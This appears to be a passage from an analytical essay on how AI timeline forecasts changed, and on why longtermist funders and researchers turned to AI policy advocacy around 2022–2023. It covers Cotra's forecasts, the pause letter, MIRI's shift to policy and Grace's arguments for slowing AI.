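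The amount of computation needed was extremely uncertain. Cotra's starting points ranged from about 10^28 operations, based on what one person learns in a lifetime, to about 10^41, based on the whole of evolution. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her own estimates were similar, with a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky valued the method for the rough limits it set rather than for any particular date.

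The result depended heavily on the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, put the values he found more plausible into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He recalled this in a discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). A critic there took it as a sign that people choose numbers to suit their intuitions, though Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with coming close on spending and the price of computation. But she had assumed training methods would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. She had warned that she had done very little research on that part.

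### The surprises of 2022

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the best score had already reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecasters had expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%.

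These forecasters may have been poor at the job, or the contest website may have made it hard to express enough uncertainty. Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a separate forecast with no such limits. The 2022 MATH score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. But systems improved more slowly than forecast at recognizing images altered to fool them, which is closer to a test of safety than of capability.

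A month after those results, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She raised the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the chance by 2030 at 15%. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the update with effective altruists on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

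Cotra's most important reason for shortening her timelines was that she now thought an AI system might only need to automate most of the work of AI research. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. If people were ten years away from building an AI scientist, but first built systems that made their own research ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year.

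She gave several other reasons:

- A system that automates AI research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make it cheaper to train.
- Simply making language models about as large as a brain might be sufficient.
- Profitable AI products would attract investment and speed up research.
- Deep learning, the method behind GPT-3, had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled.
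- Progress on some benchmarks had beaten the forecasts.
- She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

But two considerations pointed toward longer timelines. She was surprised that companies had found so few valuable uses for language models, and new research on scaling laws suggested that a brain-sized model would need more training data than she had assumed.

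Only some of these reasons concerned events since 2020. Cotra could have revised her idea of what counts as transformative without any new developments, and one commenter doubted that revision. He argued that the best scores on MATH and MMLU came from fairly simple methods combined with enormous computing power. If computing power limits AI progress more than researchers' labour does, automating the researchers will speed up progress less than her example suggests.

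Cotra also listed ways her judgement might be biased. Most of her friends had short timelines. For two years people had constantly told her that her own were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called them too short. She attributed much of the variation in people's stated timelines to "messy psychological stuff".

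Outside this circle, opinion had hardly moved by 2022. AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers when there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and still about 2060 in the summer of 2022. It fell to 2047 in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked a similar question, about the full automation of every occupation, the combined answer was 2116. *Where AI forecasting stands today*, an article on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, acknowledged that experts had no robust consensus.

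### Fast and slow forecasts since then

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Open Philanthropy of letting mistakenly long timelines control its funding. Someone who had overseen the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, replied that he now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. In 2021 he had thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2060. Another participant still gave a median of about 2045.

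Some of the shortest forecasts are for an earlier milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This could happen well before the economy grows ten times faster. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, gives median forecasts for the full automation of coding from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the group's timelines had shortened slightly by August. By contrast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) was very unlikely within 20 years.

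| Forecaster | When | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median of 2029 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median in the early 2030s |
| Karnofsky, evidently | About the end of 2025 | Transformative AI | Over 50% by about 2031 |
| Participant in the Yudkowsky discussion | About the end of 2025 | Transformative AI, as Cotra defined it | Median of about 2045 |
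| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Transformative AGI | Below 1% by 2043 |

Even people worried about AI doubt some of the fastest forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction a chance of about 6%. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, reversing an earlier expectation of a slowdown.

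Forecasters also seem to have become better at predicting benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and AI systems reached 82%. Good forecasts of next year's scores are only modest evidence about when AI will transform the economy, but they suggest that progress no longer surprises people as much as it did in 2022.

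### The worked example with less time

In the earlier example, acting now was worth 10 and waiting was worth 24, given a 20% chance (d) of losing the opportunity during the wait. If short timelines raise d to 80%, waiting is worth 30 × (1 − 0.8) = 6, while acting now is still worth 10. The group should therefore act, although it knows no more about the policy than before.

Only a very large change in timelines would move d that far. Suppose the group plans to wait until 2036 and will lose its chance only if transformative AI arrives first. On Cotra's 2020 estimate, d is 0.15 and waiting is worth 25.5. On her 2022 estimate, d is 0.35 and waiting is worth 19.5. Her update removes about a quarter of the value of waiting, but waiting is still better than acting by a comfortable margin. Even with a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036, waiting is worth 15.

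But the opportunity could close before the AI arrives. Laws take years to pass and put into effect, and AI companies may become harder to regulate as they grow richer. If a law took six years from first campaign to enforcement, a group that waited until 2030 would not have an enforceable law until 2036, so d would reach 0.35 with a much shorter wait.

*AGI x-risk timelines*, first published in 2022, makes a bolder case for urgency. It argues that people should treat the date by which AGI is 10% likely as their deadline, instead of the median. In Cotra's forecasts, the median went from 30 years away in 2020 to 18 in 2022, while the 10% date went from about 12 years away to about four. (She was later tempted to move the 10% date back by a year or two, after commenters pointed out that her figures implied an odd dip in the late 2020s.) An updated version, *AI risk timelines* (2026), puts the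 10% date in 2026.

In the example, a 10% chance of losing the opportunity reduces the value of waiting only from 30 to 27. The argument for the earlier deadline depends on the loss being human extinction, which is much worse than a missed chance to pass a good law. But if the stakes are that high, a policy that makes extinction more likely is also far worse than the −100 in the example.

Shorter timelines can also weaken the case for acting now. If transformative AI arrives soon, there is less time to notice and repeal a bad policy. In the example, if the chance of undoing a bad policy falls from 20% to 10%, acting is worth only 5, slightly less than waiting, even with d at 0.8. A group might also compromise by doing a quick study that is right 70% of the time, instead of a slow one that is right 80% of the time, so that it finishes before the opportunity passes.

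| Version of the example | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original (d = 0.2) | 10 | 24 |
| d = 0.8 | 10 | 6 |
| d = 0.8, and a bad policy is harder to undo | 5 | 6 |
| Quick study that is right 70% of the time, d = 0.2 | 10 | 16 |
| d = 0.8, and the policy is only 40% likely to be good | −8 | 4 |

### Urgency without knowledge

A shorter timeline makes waiting less valuable, but it doesn't justify supporting a policy that is expected to do harm. In the last row of the table, the policy is only 40% likely to help, so the group shouldn't push for it even if it will never get another chance, because acting is worth −8 and doing nothing is worth zero. Someone who still believed, as Karnofsky did in 2016, that regulation would probably be unhelpful or worse had no reason to support it merely because time was short.

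According to the reply, which is evidently Karnofsky's, many of those with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more aggressively on alignment research and put less effort into policy. That makes sense for someone who expects AI to arrive before a legislature can deal with it. Cotra wasn't sure how much her new estimate should change anyone's decisions. The main change she expected in her own behaviour was being "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy.

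Timelines can affect whether a policy is good if the policy slows AI development. Such a policy gives safety researchers more time, and extra time is probably worth more when there is little of it. Someone who expected advanced AI in 2050 and was undecided about slowing it might reasonably favour slowing it after changing their estimate to 2035. In the original example, raising the chance that the policy is good from 50% to 70% was enough to favour acting now. Short timelines strengthen the case much less for measures such as liability rules, whose main purpose isn't to gain time.

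Regulation could also change the forecast. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that ignored it would look bad in hindsight. He thought governments could restrict the supply of computing power because chip factories are expensive and easy to control. But he predicted only that people would try to regulate AI, and he was pessimistic about heavy-handed regulation. Another commenter doubted that governments would react before it was too late.

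### Whether GPT-3 was the trigger

If GPT-3 led longtermists to take up advocacy, it did so very slowly. Cotra did most of the work on her 2020 report before July of that year, a month after GPT-3 came out, and her median forecast for transformative AI was still about 2050. In November 2021, Karnofsky's published estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 was still at least 10%, the same as in 2016, and he has since said his 2021 view was broadly the one he had held for several years.

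Muehlhauser's case is more telling because he was responsible for AI governance grants. In July 2021, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* listed GPT-3, two papers on scaling laws and Cotra's report among the research he had found especially informative. He still advised readers to prepare instead of pressing for particular policies.

A year later, Cotra's update had no visible effect on the funders. She published it the same month Bergal defended the Long-Term Future Fund's high bar for policy projects. The open letter calling for a pause came in March 2023, two years and nine months after the release of GPT-3.

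Some longtermists may have taken short timelines seriously earlier than the published record suggests. One participant in the Yudkowsky discussion remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who already did. They didn't want to say so openly because they feared that others would conclude AI was important to get involved in without seeing the danger. Another participant said that by December 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation, had a working spreadsheet model that implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's report, although he published it only after ChatGPT's release. If beliefs did change this early, it is harder to explain why these people didn't turn to advocacy sooner.

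The foundation's staff may have needed less persuading about urgency than Yudkowsky claims, since a funder already planning for a five-year timeline had less reason to change course when the median moved from 2050 to 2040. The reply evidently from Karnofsky says that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed "plenty to motivate urgent action". Another reply says that most of the foundation's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years, partly because staff thought those were easier to influence. Both replies defend past decisions from memory, but they are supported by Karnofsky's 2016 post, in which he wrote that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked the problem.

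Shorter timelines probably account for a minor part of the change. They weakened the case for waiting and made measures to slow AI more attractive, so people who had spent years preparing were more inclined to use an opportunity when one appeared. But funders took the new evidence seriously in 2021 and 2022 without lowering their standard for supporting advocacy. They said this was because they didn't know what to ask for. Until the end of 2022, they also had little sign that governments or the public would listen.

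## What changed minds in 2022 and 2023

By April 2023 people were asking longtermists for policy ideas, but longtermists knew only a little more than before about which ideas were good. At least four things may have moved them toward advocacy: timelines had shortened, the public and officials were paying attention, concrete proposals had arrived, and others were already making policy. These causes overlap, but the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time help to separate them.

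### A letter, an article and a statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, became news a week later. Its signatories asked all AI labs to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

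The signatories also listed the least that they thought AI governance should include:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

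Of these, only money for safety research had been on Flynn's 2017 list of safe recommendations. He had called strict liability an open question.

The signatories called for a pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted. The institute published its policy recommendations on 12 April, three weeks after the date on the letter. The institute hadn't changed its mind about campaigning, which it had done since 2015, but more people were now willing to join in. The letter had over 1,100 signatures by 29 March and eventually more than 31,000.

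Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which TIME published on 29 March, he called a six-month moratorium better than none but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, without exceptions for governments or armies. He proposed limiting the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, lowering that limit over time, and having governments track every sale of the specialized chips involved. He argued that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

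He also said he was addressing the public because friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, often replied that maybe nobody should build such a machine. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. In the EA Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, some readers praised his candour. Another called the bombing of Chinese data centres suicidal, and one feared that people would stop listening if several years passed without a disaster.

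On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories did not ask for any particular policy. According to *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023), the organizers hoped to make it easier for people to voice such concerns.

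Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went further than the statement. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he argued that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions". In 2016, Karnofsky had worried about regulation coming too early.

### Hinton and Bengio

Two of the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Their warnings were harder to dismiss than those of people who had been predicting disaster for years.

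On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, he had told CBS in March that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* attributes his change of mind to the new generation of language models, above all GPT-4. Hinton compared them with the systems of five years earlier and projected the difference forward.

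Hinton hadn't signed the letter in March, but he said that companies shouldn't scale up AI further until they understood whether they could control it. This could mean a much longer wait than six months, though in these interviews he didn't propose a law to enforce the wait.

Bengio did sign, and explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably wouldn't have done so a year earlier. He said AI's unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. He also thought ChatGPT had intensified commercial competition, so companies might rush and abandon openness. Because laws take time to pass and put into effect, he wanted to raise awareness quickly.

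That August he gave a more personal account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, even though its developers had probably just used more computing power and more or better data. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he was now 90% confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

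Bengio had known the arguments for years. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood Russell's case intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course, and he carried on with his work. He changed his mind only when he saw what the new systems could do.

Shorter timelines don't lead everyone to campaign. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence. But LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

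Neither Hinton nor Bengio was a longtermist who had changed his mind about advocacy. Bengio wrote in April 2023 that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written about existential risk, and that the more tangible harms to people alive today should count too. He had never shared their reluctance about policy, and before 2023 he already favoured rules against discrimination by AI systems and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He asked for further measures because he had changed his mind about how soon AI might become catastrophically dangerous.

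### Muehlhauser and Karnofsky

On 17 April 2023, less than three weeks after the TIME article, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He recalled writing about two years earlier that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help. "Much has changed since then", he wrote, without saying what. He then listed twelve goals, such as licences for developing the most advanced models, that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome.

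He said he was publishing them because recent AI advances had led many people to ask him for such ideas. The next day he added that, although he believed the United States generally over-regulates, he favoured regulating AI because half of the experts who had answered a survey saw a reasonable chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Neither reason explains how he came to favour these twelve goals in particular.

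The rest of his reasoning has to be inferred. Experts had begun to draft details for most of the ideas, so he probably had more to choose from than in 2021. He also wrote that the political landscape sometimes shifts quickly and unexpectedly, "as I think we've seen recently". The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and he took this as a model of how one country could act first and then persuade others to join.

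Muehlhauser may also have become more concerned about the speed of AI development. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. He now thought they would probably do more harm than good, partly because they were likely to bring advanced AI sooner. He attributed this change to recent analyses, though elsewhere he seldom said what kind of evidence had changed his mind.

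He was still uncertain. He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that there were many ways each might turn out to be harmful, and that as far as he knew none was ready to implement. His 2023 list contained goals he *tentatively* thought would help, whereas in 2021 he had been looking for goals that *clearly* would. He also invited readers with useful skills, contacts or money to help develop the ideas or advocate for them. The opinions were his own, not Open Philanthropy's, and he disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares.

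Several people had told Karnofsky he should say publicly whether he favoured a pause, and he explained his position on 27 October 2023 in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He wrote that transformative AI could come soon and that the world wasn't ready for it. He still thought by default that technological progress was good and worries about it tended to be overblown, but he considered AI a big exception.

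He could say this without admitting he had been wrong in 2016, when he objected to regulation partly because the AI systems of the time posed few risks.

He had also spent much of the previous few months helping to get responsible scaling policies adopted. These are voluntary commitments by developers to tie further AI development to safety measures, so supporting them was a smaller departure from his earlier caution than supporting a licensing law would have been. ChatGPT or the change in public mood may have influenced his choice, but that is an inference. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

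### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the fullest account of its reasons. In a January 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had changed course during 2023 and would probably put policy and communication before research from then on. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they wouldn't, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

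MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He soon decided this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on how to make such a machine safe. In 2017 it began a new programme of technical research, which became its main project, but by the end of 2020, well before ChatGPT was released, its leaders had concluded that the programme had "largely failed". They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

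Bourgon said some of his colleagues found GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor more impressive than they had expected. But they already expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, so this only shortened their timelines further. In a poll that autumn, the MIRI researchers who took part gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI.

The reaction from outside surprised MIRI more. Yudkowsky's February interview on the podcast *Bankless* was better received than MIRI had expected, and his TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon thought the public statements by Hinton and Bengio "seemed pivotal" in getting people to take extinction seriously, and also cited the one-sentence statement. He then attended a Senate forum on AI, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone present for the probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario. MIRI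 wouldn't have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

MIRI's main obstacle had been that it thought an international halt too difficult to achieve, whereas Muehlhauser's had been uncertainty about whether advocacy would help or harm. MIRI had placed more hope in technical research, though it saw little progress there. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI shifted because in 2023 the research came to look less promising and the politics slightly more so. Bourgon still considered the policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

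Bourgon also argued for starting at once because, even if governments weren't ready to stop large training runs, it might be a critical time to set precedents they could build on after a future AI disaster. Flynn had instead treated the lasting effects of early policy as a reason to wait. By May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

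One member of MIRI disagreed. They thought the institute was better at research than at public communication, and that its research could support safety standards. They also expected to achieve more by persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

### Weighing the four causes

The table shows which causes each person or group gave as a reason and which can only be inferred from what they wrote.

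| | Shorter timelines | Public and official attention | Concrete proposals | Others making policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Stated | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Bengio | Stated | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Muehlhauser | Inferred | Stated, as his reason for publishing | Inferred | Inferred |
| Karnofsky | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | No sign |
| MIRI | Stated, but secondary | Stated | No sign | No sign |

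Bengio was also worried about competition between companies, and MIRI had given up hope that technical research would succeed in time.

Shorter timelines explain the scientists' shift toward advocacy better than the longtermists'. Hinton and Bengio cut decades from their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive within a few months, and spoke out almost immediately. Among longtermists, MIRI already expected advanced AI soon, and Open Philanthropy had long taken that possibility seriously.

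Public attention to AI best explains when longtermists turned to AI policy advocacy. They had seen GPT-3 in 2020 and Cotra's shorter forecast for transformative AI in August 2022, but neither had brought them an audience. ChatGPT did so within months. It also made the danger easier to explain because anyone could try it, whereas few people outside the field would read a forecasting report.

Public attention is a reason to hurry only if it might fade. In the earlier worked example, acting now was worth 10 and waiting was worth 24, assuming any campaign would succeed. Suppose a campaign succeeds half the time while people are interested, but only one time in ten after they lose interest. Acting now is then worth 5, and waiting is worth 2.4 if interest fades. If interest lasts, waiting is worth 12 and is still the better choice. Those who hurried in 2023 therefore needed to believe either that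 the public would lose interest or that their timelines were too short to allow a delay.

Concrete proposals seem to have resulted from the attention to AI more than they caused the turn to advocacy. Some had existed for years. The reading list *AI policy ideas* includes a 2020 report by Brundage and others on how AI developers could support their claims with verifiable evidence. By early 2023 one collection of policy ideas held 443 entries, many from private documents and correspondence. But Muehlhauser knew of none that governments could adopt immediately, and the Future of Life Institute called for its pause before publishing its recommendations. That summer 80,000 Hours was still asking for more proposals.

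Government moves to regulate AI don't explain the timing well, because some came too early and many too late. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, three months before Muehlhauser advised longtermists to build credibility and wait. In Washington, Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI in June 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that October, and four senators held nine forums late in the year, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*. These all came after the letter, the article and Muehlhauser's list.

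The prospect of legislation may help explain why people carried on advocating. Schumer promised prompt legislation in June 2023, but that August The Lowdown Blog (2023) observed that politicians' proposals were mostly broad ideas or requests for further study. Congress seemed determined to act but unsure how. In 2017 klevanoff had warned that other people would set AI policy if longtermists kept quiet, and this warning was much more pressing now that a Senate leader wanted a bill. None of the five in the table gave this as a reason, though, so its influence is a guess.

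### Reversal or fulfilment

People who began to lobby in 2023 seem to have been following the older advice, which had told them to prepare for such a moment, though the turn can also look like a reversal of it. Flynn had predicted a narrow window in which the community would need to mobilize many skilled people. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser told longtermists to build credibility so that they could help put good ideas into effect "once there is more strategic clarity/consensus". Brundage had thought in 2017 that advocacy might eventually be critical.

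Karnofsky's change fits this reading best. There was also some continuity in what people asked for. Muehlhauser thought creating the ability to slow AI later, in the most dangerous period, was more important than slowing it immediately, and MIRI's off switch has a similar purpose. Both proposals would let governments decide later, when they knew more, so the old concern for option value had become a reason to legislate.

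The evidence for a reversal is that the older advice was to advocate only once there was an opportunity and people knew how to use it, and only the opportunity had clearly arrived. Flynn wanted research to establish which policies to ask for before anyone began advocating, but Muehlhauser still called his ideas tentative in 2023. If the crucial period started that year, it also came earlier than he had thought most likely. The campaigners of 2023 also deliberately sought the kind of publicity that Karnofsky had feared in 2016.

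Neither description fits everyone. The Future of Life Institute had been campaigning throughout, and Bengio had never followed the advice. MIRI reversed its strategy, but mainly because it had lost hope in its research rather than because it had come to see policy work as safer. Muehlhauser's case is the most mixed, because he had told people to prepare for an opportunity and used one when it came, but with less knowledge than he had earlier said he was waiting for.

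The change was partly in what longtermists counted as caution. Bengio credits Dafoe with observing that being cautious means different things in science and in decision-making, and illustrates this with two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which he gave about a 10% chance. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. For years longtermists had tried to be cautious about policy, where a mistake might last. In 2023 many of them decided that being unprepared for AI was riskier.

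Some people in the field still combine the two kinds of caution. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to respond later. This recommendation came three years after the pause letter, but it is close to Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET in 2019.

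## The case for open advocacy

Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI Impacts published an essay on whether people worried about AI should try to slow it down, a question many of them had avoided. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) wrote that she had been arguing about this with people for many months, so the debate began before ChatGPT's release.

In her experience, people who feared that AI might kill everyone had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine, yet they thought it unrealistic to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Perhaps her firmest opinion was that people should be equally ambitious about both plans. She was more tentative about slowing AI. Her first guess was that it would "probably" be worth trying in some form, and she mainly wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

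She used "slowing down" broadly, to include cutting funding for AI in general, moving researchers from dangerous projects to safer ones, or halting some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe. She suspected that many people dropped the subject because they pictured terrorism or an impossibly perfect global agreement instead.

### Why people were reluctant

Grace collected the reasons people had given her, including several from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The table lists her answers to the main ones except the fear of losing an arms race, which needs more explanation.

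| Reason for not slowing AI | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Technology is unstoppable, so restraint would be radical and futile. | Societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering. |
| The whole world would have to cooperate. | Much coordination needs no treaty. Shared interests, stigma and similar local laws can be enough. |
| It would betray friends who work at AI companies. | Many AI researchers also fear disaster, and none has a moral right to endanger everyone else. |
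| Nobody could convince enough people. | The median AI researcher in a survey already saw a 5–10% chance of human extinction. Convincing ten leaders of AI labs might achieve a lot. |
| A delay would last only a few years. | Even one more year allows for more safety research, and for politics and public opinion to change. |
| Regulators don't understand advanced AI. | Ignorant regulation slows things down all the time. |
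| Fast progress now may be safer, and safety-minded people can do good inside AI companies. | These claims are plausible, but could also be wrong. |
| A halt might last forever. | She found this too far-fetched to answer properly. |

Her first answer is well supported, though the other side could also use one of her examples. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can restrain a valuable technology, but also that a harmful restriction can last for 30 years, as the people who advised waiting feared.

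Grace's answer about regulators departs most from the older advice. Funders had worried that officials would write clumsy rules, and she replied that clumsy rules are good enough if the aim is only to slow a broad area of activity. But a clumsy rule could also hold back safety research, or slow careful developers more than careless ones, a possibility Muehlhauser had raised in 2020.

She was more persuasive about betrayal. She acknowledged a practical risk that AI companies might retaliate against people who pushed for slower progress, but she objected to calling the push a "defection", because the word makes an ordinary disagreement sound dishonourable. She also pointed out that the worry applied only to the AI safety community, so if its members couldn't risk offending AI companies, other people could campaign instead.

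Grace suspected that some motives were more personal. People who expect AI to bring very long lives may not want a delay to make them miss out, and people who love technology dislike sounding like Luddites.

### Whether it is a race

People who fear an AI arms race worry that if one country or company slows down, a less careful one will build advanced AI first. Grace tested this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building uses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In a second version, if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. In a third, the chance of destruction is 50%. The table shows one player's expected results, calculated from her rules.

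| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building is always better when it carries no risk of destruction, whatever the other player does, and never better when destruction is certain. When the risk is 50%, each player does better by copying the other. Building is better if the other player builds (−6 rather than −10), and holding back is better if the other player holds back (0 rather than −1).

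Under Grace's rules, the game also depends on q, the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20q. This is positive when q is below 45%, and the game is then a plain arms race. From 45% to 90%, two players who trust each other can both hold back. Above 90%, neither has any reason to build.

The survey's 5–10% is well inside the arms-race range, but that range depends on payoffs Grace invented, and she noted that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research project. If each player loses 100 units from destruction instead of 10, building alone is worth 9 − 110q, and the arms race ends at a risk of about 8%. At a 10% risk, a player who trusts the other to hold back should hold back too.

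She concluded only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race. A more detailed model in her spreadsheet supported this. In one example, unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent was racing at full speed, and the opponent gained half the benefit of any safety work. The best choice was still to put all effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a better chance of winning.

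These games assume that both players know the risk. A government that puts the risk at 2% will build even if it counts extinction as a loss of 100, and its rival will then want to build too. Grace's remedy was to communicate the risk. She had written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans would have. If rivals race because they underrate the danger, telling people about it could do more good than a faster research programme.

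### What public pressure adds

Grace defended the goal of slowing AI but left open who should pursue it and how. In September 2023, Holly Elmore, who came from animal advocacy, argued for appealing to the public. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, jacobjacob introduced her as an independent organizer of protests for a pause. She and Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, attended a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September.

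Elmore's main argument was that public pressure gives advocates power that private advice doesn't. A private adviser can tell a senator that a bill is wise, but the senator also hears from companies that oppose it. Voters who care about the bill give the senator a reason to resist those companies. Public pressure can also help people who never protest. An organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities depends on the developers for access, and Elmore thought developers would grant it more readily if they needed to reassure an angry public. A company also has more to gain from a voluntary safety pledge when its reputation is in trouble.

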